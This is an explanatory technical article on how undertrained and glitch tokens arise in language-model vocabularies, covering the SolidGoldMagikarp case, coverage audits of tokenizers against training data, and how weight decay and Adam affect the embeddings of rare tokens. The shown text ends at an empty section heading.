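# Finding undertrained parts in AI models assembled from separately built pieces

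## Why a model built from separate pieces can have untrained parts

A large language model is a neural network that produces a reply one piece of text at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. A working chat assistant is assembled from components that different teams build, sometimes years apart, and each component learns from its own data. When the data for two components do not match, some of the numbers inside one of them can stay almost unchanged throughout training.

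### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a web developer types "What is fortawesome?" The first component to handle the question is the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks. It can only use tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries. Developers either build the tokenizer before training the model, usually from a much smaller sample of text than the model will later learn from, or reuse the tokenizer of an earlier model. "Fortawesome" has its own token, so the tokenizer passes the rest of the model that token's number in the list instead of the letters.

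The model then looks the number up in a table of input embeddings, which holds one learned vector for each token. The main network transforms the vectors through many layers. The model then uses a second table, the output embeddings, to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning that one table does both jobs. The developer trains the tables and the main network together on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining.

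Two more components usually come later. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train the main model further before release, so the web developer's question never passes through it. Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small scoring layer (the head) to a large pretrained network (the backbone), then training the result on judgments by people or other AI models about which of two answers is better. A safety classifier learns from labelled examples to classify questions or answers as acceptable or not.

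The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a family of models with public weights, describes a typical mix of old and new parts. The tokenizer extends GPT-4o's with tokens for a new chat format, bringing the full vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. OpenAI pretrained the models on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. It screened this text for hazardous material with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Such a process doesn't guarantee that every token in the old vocabulary appears in the new text.

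A parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a network, gets useful updates only from examples that use it. For instance, the input embedding for the token "fortawesome" is usefully updated only by training text that contains that token. If a string is common in the tokenizer's sample but very rare in the pretraining text, the vocabulary contains a token whose embedding carries almost no useful information for the rest of the network.

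Researchers can show undertraining directly in embeddings, because they can count how often each token appears in the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed it in OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied the counts. The embeddings of rare tokens were recognisable, and the measures Land and Bartolo computed from the weights tracked the counts across ten orders of magnitude. Reward models and safety classifiers have no equivalent count. Every training example adjusts the head, so the gaps are in the kinds of input it was trained on rather than in separate rows of weights, as they are in embeddings. The evidence of undertraining in these models is mostly failure on unfamiliar inputs, which can have other causes.

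### How odd strings get into a vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose a toy sample contains "karp" ten times and "car" four times. The pair "a" and "r" occurs fourteen times, more than any other, so "ar" becomes a token. The pairs "k" + "ar" and "ar" + "p" then tie at ten, and the procedure merges the one that comes first, giving "kar". The next merge gives "karp". If merging stops there, the vocabulary holds the single letters plus "ar", "kar" and "karp".

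The tokenizer still uses "ar", since it splits "car" into "c" and "ar". But "kar" was only an intermediate step in building "karp". The tokenizer turns every "karp" into the longer token, so "kar" would appear only in some other word, such as "kart". If the developer then trains the model on text without the pages about karp, the token "karp" goes unused as well. This example has two separate faults, a leftover fragment and a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's, and real vocabularies have many of both.

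The fragment " practition" in GPT-2's vocabulary is a leftover of this kind. Nearly every time those letters appear in text, GPT-2 uses its separate tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners" instead. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The search found only 13 examples of the fragment on its own, mostly misspellings and words broken at the end of a line.

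A single document can be enough to put a string into the vocabulary. The training data for the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several of its long undertrained tokens to one document that used a run of mock Latin to show the maximum length of a Java variable name. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's undertrained tokens were variable names or parts of them. In two code models with larger vocabularies, most undertrained tokens were non-Latin words or characters.

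### SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known case was found by accident. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were working on a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Along the way, they grouped GPT embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each centre to see what the cluster was about. Most clusters made sense, but the same few strange strings kept turning up at the centres, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, although Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest vectors.

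A web search for the strings turned up little, so the researchers tried them on ChatGPT. It answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan". An older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, gave stranger replies. Some were evasions ("I can't hear you"), and others spelled out a different word letter by letter. It answered one request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." The replies also varied between attempts at a setting that should have made them identical.

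Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the whole vocabulary through the repetition test. A few thousand tokens failed with the older model, and a second pass with ChatGPT cut the list to 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins reported a more controlled test in their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). They gave three models with public weights a few examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy.

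| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that the models copied a random jumble of letters and digits without much trouble, though it looks at least as odd as "SolidGoldMagikarp". This is presumably because the tokenizer cuts a jumble into short, common tokens. So the models' trouble came from particular entries in the vocabulary, not from the strangeness of the text.

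*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced many of the strings to their sources. Several are the usernames of people on r/counting, a section of Reddit where members count upward by posting one whole number after another. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were among its most prolific counters. The software developer Simon Willison reported that another member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, and that GPT-4 still garbled " davidjl" into strings like "jndl". Other tokens came from the back end of a shopping site, logs of the game Kerbal Space Program and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons.

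Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a partial explanation. The tokenizer learned from scraped web pages where these strings were frequent, but the model's training text was more heavily curated, which may have removed such pages. If so, the model had almost nothing to learn the tokens from. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports zero occurrences of the most famous names, " SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", which fits this explanation. But the paper expresses doubt that exclusion from the training data explains most of the other tokens on the list. The token " practition" supports that doubt, because it could go unused without anyone filtering out any text.

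Models that share a tokenizer but not their training data provide stronger evidence for the mismatch. Land and Bartolo picked the 2% of tokens in each vocabulary that looked most undertrained based on the model's weights. They then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens, and counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

| Tokenizer | Model | Model's training data, compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed tokens |
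|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | closer | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | further removed | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | further removed | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same collection | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same collection | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 of 993 |

These models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But with the same tokenizer, a jump from 10 or 14 to 178 is hard to explain by anything other than the data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose developers made the tokenizer.

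### Untrained, undertrained, unreachable, glitch

Writers on the subject often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and an audit that does the same will miscount.

A token is undertrained if its parameters received too few useful updates to behave reliably. This is a matter of degree, since ten appearances in training are better than none but worse than ten thousand. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that no training example used it. An auditor can identify some of these tokens in advance. For example, UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses the byte values from 0xF5 to 0xFF, so if a tokenizer has an entry for each of those bytes, no properly encoded text will use them.

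An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. The test is to turn the token back into text, tokenize that text again, and see whether the same token comes out. Failures usually come from configuration errors or from manually added tokens that conflict with the learned ones. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained. But an unreachable token may still have been trained. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them appear in the training counts. Land and Bartolo trace this partly to a change in the tokenizer software, so the tokenizer may well have produced these tokens during training even though it cannot now.

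A glitch token is any token that makes a model misbehave, whatever the reason, so the number of glitch tokens depends heavily on what counts as misbehaving. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and call it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 22,026 glitch tokens, 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 undertrained tokens, about 0.4% of the vocabulary, in the closely related Llama 3 8B. They tested only the top suspects, but that can hardly explain a fortyfold gap, because when they extended the test to nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, the count rose only from 175 to 191. A likelier reason is that language models are poor at spelling and counting letters even in words that appear millions of times in their training data, so most of the 22,026 tokens may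 be adequately trained.

### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

Benchmarks consist of ordinary text, and the tokens in question are rare in ordinary text almost by definition. If a token makes up 1 in 100 million tokens, the chance that it appears at least once in a test set of a million tokens is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%.

An average score on a test set can easily miss an undertrained token. In a pretraining run of ten trillion tokens, a token that occurs once in every 100 million would appear 100,000 times, which is probably enough to learn it. A token that appeared only 100 times in the run would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a test set of a million tokens. Even if it did appear and the model gave it a probability of one in a billion, the loss at that position would be about 21 (using natural logarithms), which would add only about 0.00002 to the average over the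 test set.

Later training does not necessarily remove the fault. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes prompting several of OpenAI's instruction-following models with the anomalous tokens. Their odd replies correlated with those of their base models closely enough to identify which base model each one came from. A reward model or classifier built on such a backbone starts with the same embeddings.

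People often give models words that benchmarks may not cover, such as product names, database fields and identifiers from code. Tang and colleagues expect glitch tokens to cause trouble with these inputs, and they cite reports of the problem in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their example, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but when the space is removed it describes a game about building forts.

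## Before training: checking the vocabulary against the training data

An auditor can find many of these faults before training begins, when they are still easy to fix, because the evidence is already in the tokenizer and the data. To find them, the auditor runs a coverage audit, which counts how often the training data will reach each part of the model. The audit starts with how the developer prepares the text.

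### Prepare text the same way at every stage

Software usually cleans text before it reaches a tokenizer, and may replace one form of a character with another, collapse runs of spaces or change line endings. If the cleaning differs between the tokenizer's sample, the model's training text and the text users type, some tokens will appear at one stage but not another. Land and Bartolo recommend cleaning text identically at all three stages and taking special care with carriage returns, the invisible characters that Windows files put at the ends of lines. In GPT-2, they found that every control character in the basic ASCII set except the newline looks untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. A tab-separated table would therefore contain many copies of a token that was probably rare in the model's training text.

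Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, describes a mismatch that made a model look better than it was. The training software built each tokenizer's list of single bytes from only the bytes in its sample. Three tokenizers that Meister trained on English text had only 224 of the 256 possible bytes, and none of them could represent an opening curly bracket. They silently deleted the missing characters. One of these was the carriage return, which occurred in 3.22% of sampled code files in the test set but in none of 10,001 sampled code files from the training mixture. A model with one of the faulty tokenizers scored 0.371 bits per byte on the test code, where lower is better. When Meister retrained the same configuration with all 256 bytes, the score worsened to 0.399. The first model had done better because the test never scored it on the characters its tokenizer deleted.

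A simple check is to tokenize some raw text, turn the tokens back into text and compare the two. *Morpheus* (2026), a paper on Turkish tokenizers, reports this test for several designs. On single lowercase words, all but one reproduced the input perfectly. On 5,000 raw lines, two common designs failed on 1.3% of lines because they turned a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, collapsed repeated spaces or dropped invisible characters. A third design failed on about three quarters of the lines. The auditor should therefore run this check on messy text.

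Some of this loss is deliberate. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) found that merging visually identical characters gave small but consistent gains in a tokenizer for Indian languages. Such merging is fine for coverage as long as the developer does it everywhere.

### Re-encode every token

The second check is the test for unreachable tokens described earlier, which needs only the tokenizer. In the notation of *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), a token t is unreachable when

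encode(decode(t)) ≠ [t].

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) explains why a failure is conclusive for an ordinary BPE tokenizer. The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, and each merge depends only on two neighbouring units. If it builds the token "kar" in some sentence, the same merges also build it from those three letters alone. So if the letters alone give a different result, no sentence can produce the token.

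A pass proves much less. The fragment "kar" in the earlier toy vocabulary passes, although the tokenizer would use it only in a word like "kart". There are also a few ways to get the test itself wrong:

- Some tokens contain only part of a character's bytes, so they cannot be turned into readable text. Land and Bartolo left these out. Purason and colleagues included them by applying the merges directly to the token's raw form.
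- Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, skip the merging step when a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry. With this shortcut on, every token passes and the test is worthless. With it off, some tokens fail even though ordinary text does produce them. It makes sense to run the test with the shortcut off, then try the failures again in real sentences with the normal settings.
- Tokenizers cut text into chunks before merging, and a change to the cutting rule can strand old tokens. StableLM2 reused an OpenAI vocabulary but added a rule that splits numbers into single digits, which should have made every multi-digit token unreachable. Land and Bartolo's test did not flag these tokens at first, because one version of the tokenizer software had a configuration error. The auditor has to test the exact version that will process the training data.

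Meister's open-source toolkit automates sixteen such checks, including reachability, byte coverage and the round trip on raw text, and gives each tokenizer a pass, a warning or a fail.

### Count each token in the real training mixture

A reachable token can still be missing from the data. To find out, the auditor runs the tokenizer over the training text after all filtering, and counts each token in the proportions that the model will see. If the mixture has several sources, the expected count for token t is

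n(t) = Σ Tₛ · fₛ(t),

where Tₛ is the number of tokens that the model will read from source s, and fₛ(t) is the share of that source made up of t. If a token accounts for 2 in every million tokens of code and the model will read 200 billion tokens of code, it should occur about 400,000 times there. Reading a source twice doubles its contribution.

Counting only a sample of the training data takes less compute, but it can't show that a token is absent from the rest. If a token doesn't occur in a random sample of a billion tokens, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a billion (the usual 95% bound), or about 6,000 occurrences in a training run of two trillion tokens. The bound is looser if the occurrences are concentrated in a few documents.

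Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran into this problem when they tried to estimate how often each of the 256 single-byte tokens appeared in Qwen3.8's training data, which are not public. They tokenized 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and weighted the results by six guesses at the training mixture. Three legal byte values never occurred in the sample, yet the model's embeddings indicated plenty of training on them.

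The method worked better for totals. Bytes that stand for parts of non-ASCII characters made up between 0.15% and 0.27% of tokens under five of the six guesses, and 0.66% under the sixth, which gave a tenth of the mixture to less common languages. For Qwen3.8-27B, a separate estimate from the weights agreed to within a factor of four. This is precise enough to distinguish a token that occurs a thousand times from one that occurs a billion times, but an outside auditor shouldn't expect much more precision.

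### Count documents as well as occurrences

Suppose a developer plans to train on two trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries. If the text used every entry equally, each would occur 20 million times. Real text uses entries very unevenly, so many occur far less often. Here are the counts for three invented tokens among the rarest, before and after the developer removes duplicate documents.

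| Token | Occurrences before | Documents before | Occurrences after | Documents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "srvlogQX" | 50,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "FreeCasinoNow" | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 1 |
| " quernstone" | 3,000 | 2,800 | 2,700 | 2,550 |

The first token is the name of a server, and all 50,000 occurrences are in one log file. The deduplication software deletes that file because it is almost identical to another server's log. The second token comes from a spam page that a thousand websites copied, and the software keeps one copy. The third is an ordinary rare word for a stone used to grind grain. The server name has about seventeen times as many raw occurrences as this word, but none of them remain in the training data after deduplication.

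So the auditor should count each token after deduplication, and also count the distinct documents that contain it. Even if the software had kept the log file, the server name would have appeared 50,000 times in nearly the same context, which would teach the model very little about using the token elsewhere.

For code, the natural unit to count is the repository, since one project can repeat a name across hundreds of files. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov and colleagues counted the repositories and programming languages that contributed to each merge in a code tokenizer, then trained a small model with that tokenizer. Low repository counts were a better sign of undertrained tokens than low language counts. The undertrained tokens included "PHPFHIR", from a single PHP project, and "chordie", from a repository of guitar tools.

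Some undertrained tokens, such as "perty" and "verride", had high repository counts because "property" and "override" are common in code. The repositories were counted during merging, before longer tokens had absorbed these fragments. An auditor who counts how many documents contain each token in the tokenizer's final output should catch undertrained tokens with either high or low repository counts.

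### Choose a cut-off

There is no agreed number of occurrences at which a token becomes safe. Land and Bartolo's measurements on OLMo show a gradual relationship between counts and embeddings, so any line is partly a matter of judgement. A practical approach is to sort the vocabulary into groups that call for different actions. The invented vocabulary might divide like this:

| Group | Entries | Action |
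|---|---|---|
| Control tokens reserved for later use | 100 | Keep on a separate list |
| Bytes that valid text never contains | 13 | Record as untrained |
| Other tokens that fail re-encoding | 287 | Fix the configuration or remove |
| Reachable, but zero occurrences | 600 | Remove or replace |
| In 1 to 99 distinct documents | 1,400 | Treat as suspect |
| In 100 to 999 distinct documents | 2,600 | Check after a trial run |
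| In 1,000 or more distinct documents | 95,000 | No action |

The limits of 100 and 1,000 documents are arbitrary, and the developer should test them. Land and Bartolo suggest doing a small training run, then looking for undertrained tokens using measures computed from the weights. If many tokens just above the cut-off look undertrained, the cut-off is too low. But the auditor has to allow for the length of the trial run. A token in 1,000 documents of the full mixture will appear in only about ten documents of a trial on 1% of the data, so it may look worse than it will at the end of full training.

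### How much the match between datasets matters

Among the models compared earlier that share a tokenizer, the GPT-2 group is weaker evidence for the effect of mismatched data than it looks, because the threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could easily have other causes. GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 also has tied embeddings while the other two models in the group don't, so Land and Bartolo had to use a different measure to choose which tokens to test. Models from a single developer can differ by just as much. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had 3,161 confirmed tokens and the 7-billion version had 800, with the same tokenizer. Cohere's Command R had 306 and the larger Command R+ had 75.

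The GPT-NeoX group, in which only OLMo was trained on different text from its tokenizer, makes a better comparison. None of its three models has tied embeddings, and Pythia and OLMo are almost the same size, at 6.7 and 7 billion parameters. One known difference is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. Pythia's developers applied it only to the embeddings used in that step, while OLMo's applied it to all of them, so OLMo's unused embeddings shrank towards zero. This may have made rare tokens behave worse, but the mismatch in data is a more natural explanation for most of the nearly thirteenfold gap in confirmed tokens.

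### Where bad entries come from

Leftover BPE fragments are the most predictable source. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, look for them with the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is how often the token appears in the finished output and F₂ is how often longer tokens built from it appear. If " includ" appears 20,000 times by itself and 1,980,000 times inside " include", " including" and the like, R is 0.01. For standard BPE tokenizers they flagged tokens with a ratio below 0.25.

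That rule alone would also catch useful pieces such as "re" and "import", which often end up inside longer tokens but can appear next to almost anything. Sun and colleagues therefore also required a token to have predictable neighbours on at least one side. With both conditions, they flagged between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma 3) of the English entries in six tokenizers.

These percentages are not rates of undertraining, because R is a proportion and 1% of a very common string can still be millions of occurrences. Fragments cause trouble mainly when someone mistypes a word. If a user types "asssembly", the tokenizer may produce "ass" and "sembly", and the second piece rarely appeared as a token in training. Errors of this kind lowered Qwen-3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.8 points, but by only 0.8 points after Sun and colleagues removed the fragments from its tokenizer.

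Unused bytes are another reliable source. Besides the eleven values mentioned earlier, valid UTF-8 never uses 0xC0 or 0xC1, which could only begin a needlessly long encoding of a character that fits in one byte. Zhang and colleagues found exactly these thirteen bytes still at their starting values in four recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. They do little harm because properly encoded text never contains them. Leaving out a legal byte is worse. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no entry for 0xF1, and Land and Bartolo found that it replaces this byte with the end-of-document marker.

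A single document can add entries to the vocabulary because BPE chooses merges only by how often a pair occurs, and a string that fills one long file can outnumber a word used across thousands. In StarCoder2, the mock Latin variable name discussed earlier contains a typing error ("ipum" for "ipsum"), so the tokens built from it would be useless even for other code that uses the same placeholder text. BPE also keeps the token from every intermediate merge, so this one string took up a series of entries. Land and Bartolo traced "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a group of Swiss German dialects, to one source file that listed solutions to a Wordle game. Another document, full of encoded data, supplied "BjKPZFq".

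Web spam gets into the vocabulary the same way, except that it is spread over many pages. GPT-4o's tokenizer has entries that appear to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. If the developer filters spam from the model's training text but not from the tokenizer's, such entries end up undertrained, like the Reddit usernames.

Bugs in text processing add a few more. The vocabulary of Yi 9B includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled the code for a new line, "\n", and left the "n" attached to the next word.

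### Keep bad entries out

The simplest prevention is to train the tokenizer on a sample of the model's own training mixture, taken after filtering and deduplication. This should remove most of the spam and the copied pages, but it won't stop a single large file from dominating a count. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count. With a limit of ten, the log file in the example would contribute ten occurrences instead of 50,000. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

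Chizhov and colleagues tested a related idea in 2026. Standard BPE merges the pair with the highest frequency. Their version multiplies each pair's frequency by the logarithm of the number of repositories that contain it. Suppose one pair occurs 10,000 times in a single repository and another occurs 3,000 times across 500 repositories. Standard BPE merges the first. Under the new scoring, the first pair gets zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and the second gets about 18,600. A longer string can't appear in more repositories than its parts do, so rejecting one merge early also prevents all the longer tokens that would have been built from it.

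They trained small models with 100 million parameters on code in 18 programming languages, using vocabularies of 32,768 entries, and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. With standard BPE, 640 were undertrained. The best variant, which also multiplied by the number of programming languages containing the pair, reduced this to 44. Since almost every token tested in the standard model was undertrained, the true total was probably higher than 640, and the improvement may be larger than the drop from 640 to 44. The new tokenizer also compressed unseen code slightly better, at 3.64 bytes per token instead of 3.62.

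The main doubt is whether this carries over to large models and ordinary prose, which were not tested. The method also needs a record of where each document came from. Most of the 44 remaining failures were fragments of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN". These fragments occur in too many repositories for the method to reject them.

Pruning can remove more, but the order matters. In the toy vocabulary, the tokenizer builds "karp" from "kar" and "p", so deleting "kar" makes "karp" unreachable. Purason and colleagues avoid this by deleting only tokens that no later merge uses. They removed 32,000 tokens from Llama 3's tokenizer and then trained 32,000 new ones for Estonian. The result contained no unreachable entries, compared with 2,309 when they simply removed the rarest tokens first.

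The restriction keeps "kar" in the vocabulary as long as "karp" is there, so most leftover fragments can't be removed. Sun and colleagues get round this by changing how the tokenizer works when in use. It runs as before, splits any unwanted fragment into smaller pieces, then merges again without the fragment. "Corruptions", previously split into "cor" and "ruptions", becomes "corruption" and "s". The tokenized text was 1.5% to 4.5% longer in their tests, but they had chosen sentences that contained at least one fragment, so the increase in ordinary text would be smaller. But every program using the model must include the extra step, or it will send the model tokens that the developer meant to stop using.

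### Weigh a smaller vocabulary against longer text

A smaller vocabulary leaves fewer rare entries to train, but it cuts text into more tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Removing only the rarest entries adds very few tokens. If the 1,400 suspect tokens in the worked example occur 500 times each on average, and removing them splits each occurrence into three tokens, the training text grows by 1.4 million tokens, less than 0.0001% of the total. Chizhov and colleagues found that they could remove the 2,000 most suspicious tokens from their standard BPE tokenizer, about 6% of its vocabulary, without making the tokenized text any longer.

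Further up the list, the harm is modest on average. Rana and colleagues compared vocabularies of different sizes on 22 Indian languages, English and code.

| Vocabulary size | Average tokens per word |
|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1.86 |
| 200,000 | 1.82 |
| 225,000 | 1.79 |
| 250,000 | 1.75 |

Enlarging the vocabulary from 180,000 entries to 250,000 shortens the tokenized text by about 6%. Rana and colleagues didn't think the gain beyond 200,000 was significant. They also found it better to fill the last tenth of the vocabulary with common phrases such as "in the morning" than with ever rarer word pieces. In a model with about a billion parameters, this left far fewer tokens with embeddings that resembled those of unused tokens.

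An average can hide large losses for particular languages. Zhang and colleagues tokenized the same text with Qwen3.8's vocabulary of about 248,000 entries and MiniCPM5-2B's vocabulary of about 131,000. The smaller vocabulary needed slightly fewer tokens for English web pages, partly because Qwen's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, but nearly three times as many for Arabic.

Such gaps also depend on how many of a vocabulary's entries are in each language. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has about 200,000 entries, yet its tokenizer uses more than twice as many tokens for Thai as MiniCPM5-2B's does, because fewer of its entries are Thai. So a developer who cuts a vocabulary should measure the length of text in tokens for each language the model is meant to serve.

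## What happens during training to parts the data rarely reach

Even after a careful count, a vocabulary will contain some tokens that rarely occur in the training text. A few lines of arithmetic show what training does to their embeddings and what an auditor should record during the run.

### Input embeddings shrink or stand still

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens, often millions of them, in a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer, usually Adam, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, controls how far each parameter moves.

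Each token has its own row in the table of input embeddings. If a token isn't in the batch, its row had no influence on the predictions, so its gradient is exactly zero. Adam averages over recent gradients, so a row keeps moving for a few dozen steps after its token occurs. After that, only weight decay can change it. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies each parameter at every step by

1 − ηλ,

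where λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, which looks harmless but compounds.

| Steps without the token | Length of the row, relative to its start |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 |
| 200,000 | 0.0025 |
| 500,000 | 0.0000003 |

At this rate a row loses half its length about every 23,000 steps, so when a token appears matters as well as how often. If every document containing a token comes in the first tenth of a 500,000-step run, the row shrinks to about a millionth of its length by the end. Real runs change the learning rate, so the auditor has to sum ηλ over the steps. The row's length is multiplied by about e to the minus that sum.

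Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this prediction on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data are public. They found 251 input rows with lengths below 10⁻⁶. Of these, 250 had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², within the range of about 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹² expected from the model's learning-rate schedule for a row that never gets a gradient. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, but this is weak evidence by itself because the full run covered 5.13 trillion. The lengths are much stronger evidence, since a single late occurrence would have moved a row by far more than 10⁻¹².

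Tokens that occur occasionally end up with embedding rows of intermediate length. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, trained small networks with decay on the embedding table. The rows of frequent tokens settled at lengths of 0.96 to 0.99 times √(η/2λ), a level that depends only on the optimizer's settings. Rows of moderately frequent tokens settled at 0.69 times that level and those of rare tokens at 0.36, while rows of tokens that never occurred shrank to zero. A row's length can therefore indicate undertraining.

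### Developers apply decay differently

The arithmetic above assumes that decay applies to every row at every step. Pythia and several other well-known models were exceptions.

| Models | Decay on input embeddings | Row of a token that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1.7, OLMoE | Every row at every step | Shrinks towards zero |
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Only rows in use at that step | Keeps its starting value |
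| OLMo v1, OLMo 2 | None | Keeps its starting value |

Land and Bartolo found that short embedding rows were still a good sign of undertraining in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, although none were close to zero. For OLMo v1, they had to rely on the output embeddings instead. OLMo 2 may be easier to check because the rows that do get trained grow so much. In the 1-billion-parameter version, Nakatsuka and Kubo measured the typical size of an entry in the embedding table as 0.020 at the start of training and 0.153 after 300,000 steps. A row that had never received a gradient would still be at about 0.020.

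The evidence on whether to apply weight decay to embeddings is mixed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that decay made the embeddings very small, which produces large gradients in the early layers. Exempting embeddings from decay cut a score for sudden spikes in training from 0.16 to 0.092. *OLMoE* (2024) tested the same choice and found only a minor difference, slightly in favour of decay. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's small networks, decaying the embeddings raised the final loss by 0.04 to 0.06. An auditor can work with either choice but has to know which one the developer made, and model documentation often leaves it out.

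### Output embeddings drift together

To predict the next token, the model compares its hidden state h, the vector that the main network has computed for the current position, with every row of the output table. This gives each token i a probability pᵢ. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient for that token's row as

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h,

where yᵢ is 1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Each step therefore moves the correct token's row towards h and every other row slightly away from it. A token that is never correct only ever moves away. Hidden states have a good deal in common, so all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction.

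With plain gradient descent, the drift would be slow. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the gradient on its row is only a millionth of h. But Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a row whose gradients are always tiny still takes steps of normal size. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained a small model on synthetic data with a vocabulary of 4,096 entries, half of which never occurred. Under gradient descent with momentum, the model typically gave an unused entry a probability of about 1 in 700,000. Under Adam, this fell to about 1 in 800 billion. Adding weight decay raised it only to about 1 in 800 million.

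Drift alone doesn't prove that a token is unused. The gradients for the whole vocabulary always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row where it started. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that Adam shifts the whole table because it scales the updates to the rows of rare and common tokens differently. The auditor should therefore look for rows that move together with those of unused tokens.

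Kar also found that Adam shortchanges tokens that do occur, if they are rare enough. Tokens expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch got, on average, about a fifteenth of the probability that their frequency called for. Slowing Adam's running average almost removed the effect. By Kar's formula, the bias becomes substantial when

(1 − β₂) / (qB) > 1,

where q is the token's frequency, B is the batch size in tokens and β₂ sets how slowly the average forgets. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of four million tokens, this covers any token that occurs fewer than about 25,000 times in a run of two trillion. Many of these would pass a simple count. Kar's experiments were small, though, and nobody yet knows whether the effect is measurable in large models.

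Unused tokens also become hard to tell apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a bound for gradient descent with decay. If two tokens are never correct, then at each step the distance between their output rows is at most

(1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × the previous distance,

where r is the greatest length of a hidden state and p is the highest probability the model gives either token. Once p falls below λ/r², the rows move closer at every step. The proof doesn't cover Adam, so they also trained small models with it and held 100 tokens out of the data. The rows of the held-out tokens became much more alike than those of other tokens, in some cases even without decay.

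### What tying changes

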